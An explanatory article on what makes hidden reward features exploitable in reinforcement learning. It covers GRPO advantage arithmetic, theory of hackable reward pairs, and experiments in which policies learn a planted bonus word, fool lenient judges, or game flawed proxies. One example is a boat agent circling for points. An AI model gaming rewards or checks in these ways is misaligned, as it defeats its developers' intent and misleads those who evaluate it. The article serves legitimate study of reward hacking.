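# What makes a hidden reward feature exploitable in reinforcement learning

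## What is a hidden reward feature, and how does reinforcement learning act on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A hidden reward feature is a property of the output that raises the score even though the task does not require it and the designers did not intend to reward it. In some training runs the property spreads until nearly every output has it, while in others the scoring rewards it throughout training and the model's behaviour never changes in response.

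Take a language model with the instruction to write a short text on the benefits of exercise. Nine conditions come with it: exactly five sentences, eight to fifteen words in each, everything in lowercase, no commas, the word "energy" at least twice, and so on. A program checks the conditions and scores the text by the share it meets. The same program also searches the text for the word "silver" and adds to the score if it finds it. The instruction says nothing about silver. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments from a company that offers hosted model training, planted the word on purpose, so that the researchers could watch what training does with it. The score combines the two parts with a weight $w$:

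$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}$$

Here "visible" is the share of conditions met, and "hidden" is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. With $w$ set to 0.3 for illustration, a text that meets all nine conditions without the word earns 0.70. A text that meets only six but contains "silver" earns about 0.77, so the worse text scores higher.

The *policy* is the model being trained, a probability distribution over possible responses to a *prompt*, the instruction it receives. A *rollout* is one response that the trainer samples from the policy and scores, and the *reward* is that score, a single number. The *intended reward* is the part of the reward that tracks the task the designers wanted done, here the nine conditions. The hidden reward feature is "Silver"; some writers call a hidden reward feature a side-channel reward. When a policy collects reward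 in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, researchers call it reward hacking.

Outside experiments, hidden reward features arise without anyone planting them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words than to outputs for the same task without them. Hidden features also arise when no simple rule can check an answer and developers use a second language model, called a judge, to compare it with a reference answer, because judges consistently miss some errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested several judges on 471 mathematics problems and found one that accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of them.

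### Rewarded, exploitable, exploited

That 63% is a property of the judge. It shows that the bracket is a *rewarded* feature, meaning that responses that contain it score higher than they should. Anyone can check this without training a model, by giving the judge the string and counting how often it outputs yes.

A feature is *exploited* in a training run if training made it much more common because it increased the reward. Studies use different thresholds for "much more common." Lyu and colleagues require a rise of five percentage points over the starting level, held at two consecutive evaluations, while Prime Intellect mostly counts the steps until half of the responses contain the word. The step numbers from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

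*Exploitable* lies between the two. A feature is exploitable if training could make it common, given this scorer, this starting policy and this much training. Because this depends on the policy as well as the scorer, a list of a judge's flaws is not enough to determine whether a feature is exploitable. Lyu and colleagues cite a result from Huang and colleagues, who trained policies against two related judges. The policy did not exploit the first judge, even though that judge had failed tests at high rates before policy training, but it did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the first.

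Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from a small model and found that only 19 matched any of fourteen patterns known to fool judges. For their control runs, they then trained one version of the model on a set of its own correct answers, and another on the same set with some answers replaced by the judge-fooling patterns. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning against the same judge, the most easily fooled of the core group. The first version never exploited the judge in three runs of 300 steps, while the second did so in all three of its matching runs. Because the patterns made up about a quarter of the second version's training set, these runs are weak evidence of how often exploitation arises by itself. They do show that a policy can fail to learn a feature that is rewarded throughout training, because it hardly ever produces that feature.

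Exploitability is the hardest of the three properties to rule out. A run that ends in exploitation proves that the feature was exploitable, but a run that ends without it doesn't prove that the feature wasn't. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports a failed attempt to elicit hacking by reinforcement learning on a dataset with built-in opportunities for it, chiefly with 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. More training steps or a different starting model might have changed the result, but we can't tell from a null result like this whether either would have.

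### The policy gradient

To see why the starting policy matters so much, one has to look at how a score changes a model. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable parameters, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y),$$

and so needs to know in which direction to move $\theta$. It cannot run through every possible text. A small identity gets around this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The direction of improvement thereby becomes an average over responses drawn from the policy itself, and a sample can estimate an average. With $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ the estimate is

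$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of response $y_i$ fastest. The *advantage* $A_i$ sets how strongly the update raises that log-probability, or lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. In REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, the advantage is the reward. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from REINFORCE. The trainer takes a small step along $g$, samples fresh responses from the changed policy and repeats.

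The formula does not include the reason for a reward. A text containing "silver" gets one number, and the update raises the probability of the whole text, including the sentence about sleep as well as the word that earned the bonus. "Silver" gains more than the other words only because it keeps appearing in high-scoring texts while the wording around it varies. Prime Intellect says each rollout provides effectively one bit of information, which is whether it scored better or worse than the group average.

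The sum also includes only sampled responses. The policy has no access to the scoring program, so a bonus for a word it never writes has no effect on $g$. The probability of that word may still drift a little because all responses share the same parameters, but the bonus does not contribute to the drift.

### Baselines and the group-relative advantage

Raw rewards work poorly as advantages. In the exercise task, every score lies between 0 and 1, so with $A_i = R(y_i)$ the update raises the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones. Much of the effect then depends on which responses the trainer happened to sample. If eight responses all score around 0.7, the useful information is in the differences between their scores, but eight large updates in unrelated directions obscure it.

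The usual cure is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a reference level for the prompt, so that only responses above it go up. This looks as if it might bias the training, and it does not. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the short proof, which for a whole response reads

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

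The baseline $b$ does not change the expected direction of the update, because the response probabilities sum to one and its contribution averages to zero. This holds if $b$ is independent of the response being scored, though it may depend on the prompt. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the noise in the update.

The standard baseline is the policy's expected reward on that prompt. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate it, which takes a lot of compute when the policy is a large language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the group grows, the error of this estimate approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward. The group mean includes the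 reward of the response being evaluated, which slightly violates the independence condition. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this only shrinks every centred reward by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, so a slightly larger step size compensates for it.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the *group-relative advantage*:

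$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the centred rewards within a group add up to zero. Dividing them all by the same number does not change that, so a response can have a positive advantage only if another in its group has a negative one. Practical implementations of GRPO also limit how far one batch can move the policy, and many add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Several variants leave out the division, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a setting that turns it off.

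### One group of eight, worked by hand

Suppose the trainer samples eight texts on exercise, all eight meet the same number of conditions, and one happens to contain "silver". Their rewards differ only in the hidden part, which is 1 for the text with "silver" and 0 for the other seven.

The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The text with the word lies 0.875 above it and each of the others 0.125 below. The squared deviations are 0.7656 once and 0.0156 seven times, which add up to 0.875. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1094, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.331. The advantages follow:

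$$A_{\text{silver}} = \frac{0.875}{0.331} \approx +2.65 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

The update pushes the one text with "silver" up seven times as hard as it pushes any of the other seven down. To calculate the standard deviation, Bay and Yearick divide the sum of squared deviations by eight. Some software divides by seven, the usual correction for a small sample, which makes the standard deviation 0.354 and the advantages +2.47 and −0.35. The formula in Lyu and colleagues uses the same correction, so published advantages for groups of this size can differ by about 7% depending on the convention.

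Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus, as long as nothing else in the reward varies. With $w$ at 0.3, the deviations become 0.2625 and −0.0375, the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion to 0.099, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. A weight of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages. The exception is a bonus so tiny that it is comparable to the small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero (*OR Else*, 2026). Once the eight texts also differ in how many conditions they meet, both differences enter the same mean and standard deviation, and the relative weight of "silver" matters again. The weight also matters in variants that skip the division, where a weight of 0.3 would give advantages of 0.26 and −0.04.

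Now suppose none of the eight texts contains the word "silver". Every hidden reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. The small constant in the denominator makes each advantage 0 instead of an undefined 0/0, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The scoring program would have rewarded "silver" if any of the texts had contained it.

If all eight contain the word, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so the deviations and advantages are again zero. Every text receives the full bonus, but the policy learns nothing from it. Bay and Yearick call a group with identical rewards silent. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, treats such groups as wasted computation. It discards prompts on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong and samples others in their place.

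The trainer gets no learning signal from a group without "silver" or from a group full of it, so it cannot distinguish them. The policy has not found the bonus in the first case, while in the second the bonus may already dominate the policy. Mixed groups move the policy toward the hidden feature. The scoring rule was the same in all three examples, and it does not by itself determine how often mixed groups occur.

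There are two accounts of what determines which rewarded features training exploits, and how fast. In the *misspecification account*, the explanation is the gap between the reward and what its designers meant. In the *dynamics account*, that gap is only a precondition, and the course of training determines whether and when the policy exploits it. Prime Intellect argues for the dynamics account as a complement to the older view, which it grants is "partially true".

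## Does a flawed reward function explain exploitation by itself?

The misspecification account is the older of the two, and its standard example is a boat race. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent trained to score highly would finish the race. Instead, it found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after each hit, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly, even while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). DeepMind (2020) explained that rewarding the targets had changed the *optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected reward, from finishing the race to going in circles. On this view, a better training algorithm would have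 made the agent more likely to circle in the lagoon.

Researchers call the reward that training actually uses the *proxy*, and compare it with the intended reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a current account of how the two diverge. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they build a proxy from human ratings, AI labels or checking programs. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

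A bad policy could also result from poor training on a good reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ruled this out for three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot movements. On new pairs, the learned reward scored the better movement higher 93 to 98% of the time. They then trained one policy on this reward and another on the intended one. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, the first policy spun the arm very fast and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for the second. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the successful one, so the failure came from an error in the reward and not from poor training.

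### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the account its central theorem. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected intended reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

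In words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the intended reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the intended reward.

The theorem covers all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same reward. A proxy can therefore be close to the intended reward and still be hackable.

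The reason is that expected reward is linear. In a task with many steps, a policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions: the reward for an action in a state, times the number of times the policy can expect to take it there (its visit count, with later visits discounted). When a whole response counts as one step, the visit count is simply the probability of the response, and the sum is $\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$. Now take two rewards that are not constant and do not rank policies identically. Linearity guarantees a shift of probability between responses that raises the expected proxy reward and leaves the expected intended reward where it was. Add a second shift that lowers the intended reward, small enough that the proxy still comes out ahead, and the result is a hackable pair. (If the two rewards are exact opposites, any two policies that they rank differently will do.)

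In the exercise task, even a small bonus for the word "silver" can make the proxy reward rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose the bonus has a weight of only 0.01 and each of the nine conditions is worth 0.11. A text that includes the word then can't score higher than one that meets more conditions, but a policy that uses the word can still score higher on average than a better policy. Policy A always meets all nine conditions and never writes "silver", so its intended reward is 1 and its proxy reward is 0.990. Policy B always writes "silver" but misses one condition in one text out of twenty, and earns about 0.994 on both. The proxy therefore ranks B above A, even though A has the higher intended reward.

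Skalse and colleagues tested whether the result still holds when fewer policies are considered. It holds for policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy exists. In their example, a robot can clean or not clean each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The finite-list result offers little protection when training a language model, because the model samples its responses and its probabilities change continuously.

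### Training on flawed rewards

Whether training reaches the bad policies has to be tested by experiment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks whose sizes differed by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases the intended reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. For example, one traffic reward used average speed in place of average commute time. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped these cars on the ramp permanently, so the other traffic moved fast but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

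Proxy and intended reward correlated negatively in this merging task, but not in the other three environments where this correlation was tested. Exploitation also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive, so a proxy that tracks the intended reward well on ordinary behaviour can still fail under optimisation.

Pan and colleagues (2022) concluded that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, but later work has not consistently supported this. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between coding agents' performance on visible and held-out tests is smaller for stronger models, though never zero. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, though the 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking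 in its coding environment only above a certain model size, which is closer to Pan and colleagues' result. Extra ability seems to help a model both find loopholes and do the task properly, and which effect is stronger depends on the setting.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage builds up during optimisation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. As their measure of distance they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the trained policy from its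 starting point. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond it the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and thus a later and higher peak.

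These measurements support the misspecification account, since a better proxy can safely be optimised further. Changing the policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. Gao and colleagues compared only those two sizes, so this is tentative evidence. Their curve also gives some support to the dynamics account, because the proxy has the same flaw before and after the peak, and how far training has gone determines whether optimising it helps or harms.

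### From a bad pair of policies to a bad training run

The theorem on hackable pairs proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about the path training takes, and they state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high intended reward, which training is unlikely to reach. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

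Almost every pair of rewards is hackable, so hackability cannot distinguish the flawed rewards that training exploits from those it doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the intended reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if its optimal policy earns less intended reward than the reference policy does. The definition now includes a starting point, but it compares that point only with the optimum, and a real training run may stop long before it gets near the optimum.

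Four of the nine flawed rewards in the 2022 experiments did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so both rewards rose together. Another Riverraid reward penalized jerky movement too lightly. Using larger networks with this reward did not reduce the intended reward, but during longer training the intended reward rose at first and then fell.

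### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which responses gain probability under the policy gradient, and sorted reward errors by the result. Their theory covers a simple case. There is one prompt and a finite list of responses. The policy gives each response a score, called a logit, that is linear in the policy's parameters, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training uses exact gradients instead of sampled ones and takes infinitely small steps. If the responses share no features, the logit of a response $y$ changes at the rate

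$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ the policy's current expected proxy reward. The bracket is the advantage. A response therefore rises quickly only if it is already fairly common and also earns more than the average.

Some reward errors are harmless because the response still earns less than the policy's average reward, $V$. Suppose a grader gives a wrong answer 0.2 instead of 0, while $V$ is 0.5. The answer's advantage is negative with or without the error, and it stays negative during training because $V$ never falls under exact gradients.

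Other flaws are harmless because the affected response is rare. Take two rewards that differ only on a set of responses, and train one copy of the policy on each. Shang and colleagues prove that, for any chosen distance and length of training, the two copies stay within that distance throughout training if the set's starting probability is low enough. This is expected when training uses sampled responses, but the proof shows that it also holds when every response enters the gradient, because each response's contribution is scaled by its probability. The result is consistent with the behavior of the small model that hardly ever produced judge-fooling patterns and never learned to exploit its judge. But the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so for any given starting probability, the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training.

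The most familiar harmful error is a top reward for a bad response, which can lead to reward hacking as in the boat race. A less obvious one involves middling rewards, and a small numerical experiment in the paper brings it out. There are five possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5. Three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 0.45. The expected reward is then

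$$V = 0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.45 \times 1 = 0.$$

The logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the mediocre one at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Because probabilities sum to one, the best response at first loses probability even though its logit is rising. Soon the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time. By then $V$ is close to 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2. Its probability is also tiny, so training barely changes the policy. If the mediocre response gets a reward of −1 instead, $V$ starts at −0.9 and the best response is the only one with a positive advantage, so the policy converges directly to it.

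An error in the reward can help training by scoring a mediocre response too low, which keeps the policy from settling on it. An error can also stall training for a long time by giving a middling reward to a bad response that is more common than the best one. This need not cause reward hacking, since the best response still has the highest reward.

The accompanying theorem compares training times as the starting probability $p$ of the best response goes to zero. With the middling reward, the policy needs a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ to come close to the best result, and without it at most order $p^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit, but so slowly that, ignoring constants, $p$ must shrink by a factor of ten trillion for the ratio to grow tenfold. The theorem alone therefore gives little idea of how long the delay is in practice. Other theorems link slow learning to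 low initial reward variance, but that is not the cause here, because the initial variance is higher with the middling reward than without it. If the mediocre response shares enough features with the best one, rewarding it may instead help the policy reach the best one.

### The same reward model with four starting policies

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, prompts with two extra conditions, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained it with GRPO. One version of the reward gave half a point for each condition, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. If the goal is to meet both, the first version gives a middling reward to a bad response. When the model started out much better at one condition than at the other, it could learn only the easier one from half points, while the all-or-nothing reward could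 teach it both. However, the all-or-nothing reward worked in only roughly half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither condition. For some other pairs with an equally uneven start, half points taught both conditions without trouble, so the starting probabilities alone do not determine the outcome.

Their larger experiment bears more directly on whether a flawed reward is enough to explain exploitation. They trained four starting models with each of thirteen reward models, with three runs per combination, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the intended reward. One of the thirteen, internlm2-1_8b-reward, agreed with ArmoRM on 82.8% of the preference examples, which is typical of the group. The table shows the average change in intended reward after training with internlm2-1_8b-reward, next to the range for the other twelve.

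| Starting policy | Trained on internlm2-1_8b-reward | Trained on the other twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.238 to +0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.348 to +0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.212 to +0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.011 to +2.257 |

Every row uses the same flawed reward model. It was the best of the thirteen for OLMo, but it made the smaller Llama much worse. After training, the smaller Llama won 0.9% of comparisons against its own untrained version, as judged by a GPT model. On a second set of prompts it lost 0.69 on average, but the standard deviation over three runs was 0.92, so even the reward model and the starting policy together did not determine the outcome.

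This is good evidence that flaws matter differently for different policies, but weaker evidence for the particular categories. Shang and colleagues built a revised accuracy score that ignores ranking errors when the wrongly favoured responses earn less than the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in intended reward better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theorem about rare responses would suggest weighting the examples by how likely the policy is to produce the responses, but this did not consistently help.

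### The case for closing the gap

A defender of the misspecification account can accept all these results, because without a gap between proxy and intention there is nothing to exploit. If the bonus for "silver" is removed, a policy gains nothing by writing the word, however often it did so at the start. The protection that comes from the course of training is also fragile, because an error that is harmless for one model may ruin another, as the table shows. A developer who leaves the error in place therefore has to check again whenever the starting model, the prompts or the length of training changes. Closing the gap is the only remedy that works for every policy and any amount of optimisation.

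Some recent results support improving the reward function. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a reward that considers the model's answer improved results on average at every model size, while a reward based only on outcomes still failed at the largest size. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for the corrected reward performs at least as well as the reference policy.

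The defender is right about what a complete remedy would be. Getting there is another matter, because by the theorem on hackable pairs the proxy would have to rank all policies exactly as the intention does. Learned rewards approach that standard slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the 2022 work on over-optimisation to the amount of data behind the proxy. With $M$ human comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in intended reward that one can achieve grows roughly as

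$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

In their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend matching the amount of training to the quality of the reward, by letting the policy move further from its start only as fast as $\log M$ grows. A perfect reward would not make training perfect either, since in the example with five responses, training stalls only with the faithful reward.

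The gap is necessary for exploitation, almost by definition, since a feature counts as exploited only if it spread because the reward favoured it. But the gap is not sufficient. Every hidden reward feature has such a gap, including the judge-fooling patterns that the small model never learned, so the gap cannot explain why only some features were exploited. The rate equation of Shang and colleagues indicates that, unless a response gains through its resemblance to others, the policy must already produce it with some frequency, and it must receive more reward than the policy's current average. The first condition depends only on the policy, and the second depends on both the policy and the reward.

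## What happened when a hidden reward was planted and the conditions around it were varied?

If the course of training determines which flaws matter, the same flaw should have different effects under different conditions. Jessica Li tested this at Prime Intellect in May 2026, in the experiments that the exercise task and the word "silver" come from. Researchers have learned much of what they know about reward hacking by noticing odd behavior in deployed models and tracing it back to a fault in the reward. Li instead planted a fault, a bonus for one word, and then changed the task, the word or the instructions around it.

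A keyword suits this purpose because checking whether the exploit occurred only requires looking for the word in the text. The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, and each run trained it for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each run took about half an hour and cost $0.64. Some of the runs with system messages used a related model with three billion parameters.

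Li does not report the weight $w$ of the bonus, the number of rollouts per prompt or the number of runs per setting. Prime Intellect's manual *Advanced Configurations* defines the batch size as a number of rollouts, so each step used 128 texts, or 16 groups of eight if Li kept the group size in the manual's example. The default advantage, according to the company's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, is the reward minus the baseline for the prompt, without division by the standard deviation. Under that default, all the speeds below depend on the unreported $w$.

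These speeds also come from fast training. Prime Intellect's general advice to customers puts a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ at the top of the range for "more aggressive training", which carries a higher risk of collapse. (The figure is for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.) For stable training, the company recommends batches of 512 or more and models of at least 14 billion parameters.

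### From "Tuesday" to "whisper"

The first runs varied the starting rate, using a prompt that asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Li at first rewarded several words at once, and the ones that belong most naturally in a forest story spread fastest. Li then rewarded each word in a separate run, having chosen the words by trial and error to range from out of place to almost inevitable.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
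|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100, still rising) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The untrained model hardly ever wrote "Tuesday" in stories set in an ancient forest, where the word is out of place. After 100 training steps, nearly half the stories contained it, a rise of about 300-fold. Prime Intellect concludes that hidden rewards have "no rarity floor", meaning that a low starting rate delays the exploit but does not rule it out. It therefore advises developers not to dismiss a flaw in the reward just because the model rarely does what the flaw rewards.

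Li also reports that each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps above a rate of about 1%, and that the curve flattens below 1% because an early "search" phase takes up most of the time. The table only weakly supports these claims. "Whisper" was already in most stories before training began, so its zero doesn't measure speed, which leaves only "midnight" and "forgotten" as evidence for the rule about common words. Between those two, a fivefold increase in rate saved seven steps, or about three per doubling. Among the rare words, "copper" and "ocean" took about equally long, but "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper" at half the rate, so the curve steepens there instead of flattening.

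The starting rates of the rare words are uncertain. All six percentages exactly match word counts from 640 responses, or five batches of 128. If Li measured them that way, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A 95% confidence interval for a word seen once in 640 responses runs from about 0.004% to 0.87%, so "Tuesday" may not have been rarer than "ocean". The data still support a coarser contrast between the two words that started between 1% and 10%, which took over within 18 steps, and the three that started lower, which needed 44 or more.

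In practice, the number of samples sets a floor on how rare a feature can be and still be exploited. Li's condition for exploitation is only a starting probability above zero, and a language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so taken literally the condition excludes almost nothing. But a run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each produces only 12,800 texts. A word that the policy writes once in a million texts has about a 1.3% chance of appearing among them, unless training raises its probability for some other reason.

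Lyu and colleagues encountered this floor in a further run with a model that had not learned the judge-fooling patterns beforehand. In that run, 5 of 76,800 responses matched one of the patterns, a rate about 24 times lower than that of "Tuesday", and exploitation never began. Prime Intellect would expect it to begin in a longer run, but a developer with a fixed budget of steps may finish training before it does. Other experiments by Lyu and colleagues show that the starting rate alone is not enough to predict when exploitation begins.

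The forest runs also favoured the bonus because their prompt had no conditions for the model to work on, which presumably left training little else to improve. "Silver" partly makes up for this, because it also started near zero but had to spread in a task with nine conditions.

### Changing the difficulty of the task

In the next runs, Li kept the exercise prompt and the bonus for "silver", and changed only how the visible conditions counted towards the score. Li ran the standard version with nine conditions, a variant that counted only seven, and another that counted only the easiest. Two more variants used all-or-nothing scores, where one required a text to pass every condition and the other required it to pass at least one.

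| What the visible score required | What happened to the visible score | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| The easiest condition only | at 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition met | at 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Share of nine conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

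"Silver" spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the model had already mastered the task, and most slowly when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect calls this moderate difficulty a "goldilocks zone" where training is most resistant to reward hacking, and recommends choosing tasks in that range.

But the word reached half the texts in all five settings, so in these runs moderate difficulty delayed the exploit, by 39 steps between the extremes, but didn't prevent it. A delay can still be useful. If a developer had stopped the seven-condition run at step 50, they would have had most of the gain on the task with less of the word than in the other runs, though training to step 100 would have produced the exploit anyway.

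The first three settings give a rough estimate of the noise in the table. They used the same prompt, and the visible score hardly varied between texts, so the bonus for "silver" was almost the only thing that made one text score higher than another. By Li's explanation, these runs should have taken about equally long, but they took 38, 47 and 51 steps. Given that 13-step spread, the seven-step difference between 51 and 58 means little.

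Only the seven-condition run differs clearly from the rest, and it differs just as much from the other improvable task, which had nine conditions. The explanation doesn't easily account for the difference between those two, because the word spread sooner with nine conditions even though the visible score rose more (0.28, against 0.18 with seven). Perhaps the timing of the improvement matters more than its size, or this may be chance. The order of the five settings agrees with the theory, but establishing that order would take several runs of each.

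### A rule against the letter v

One natural defence, adding a condition that the exploit violates, made the exploit stronger when Li tried it. The condition forbade words with the letter "v", which rules out "silver". Li's explanation is that the letter is so common that the rule also limited how high the visible score could go. Once that score levelled off, the bonus was the only part of the reward that could still increase.

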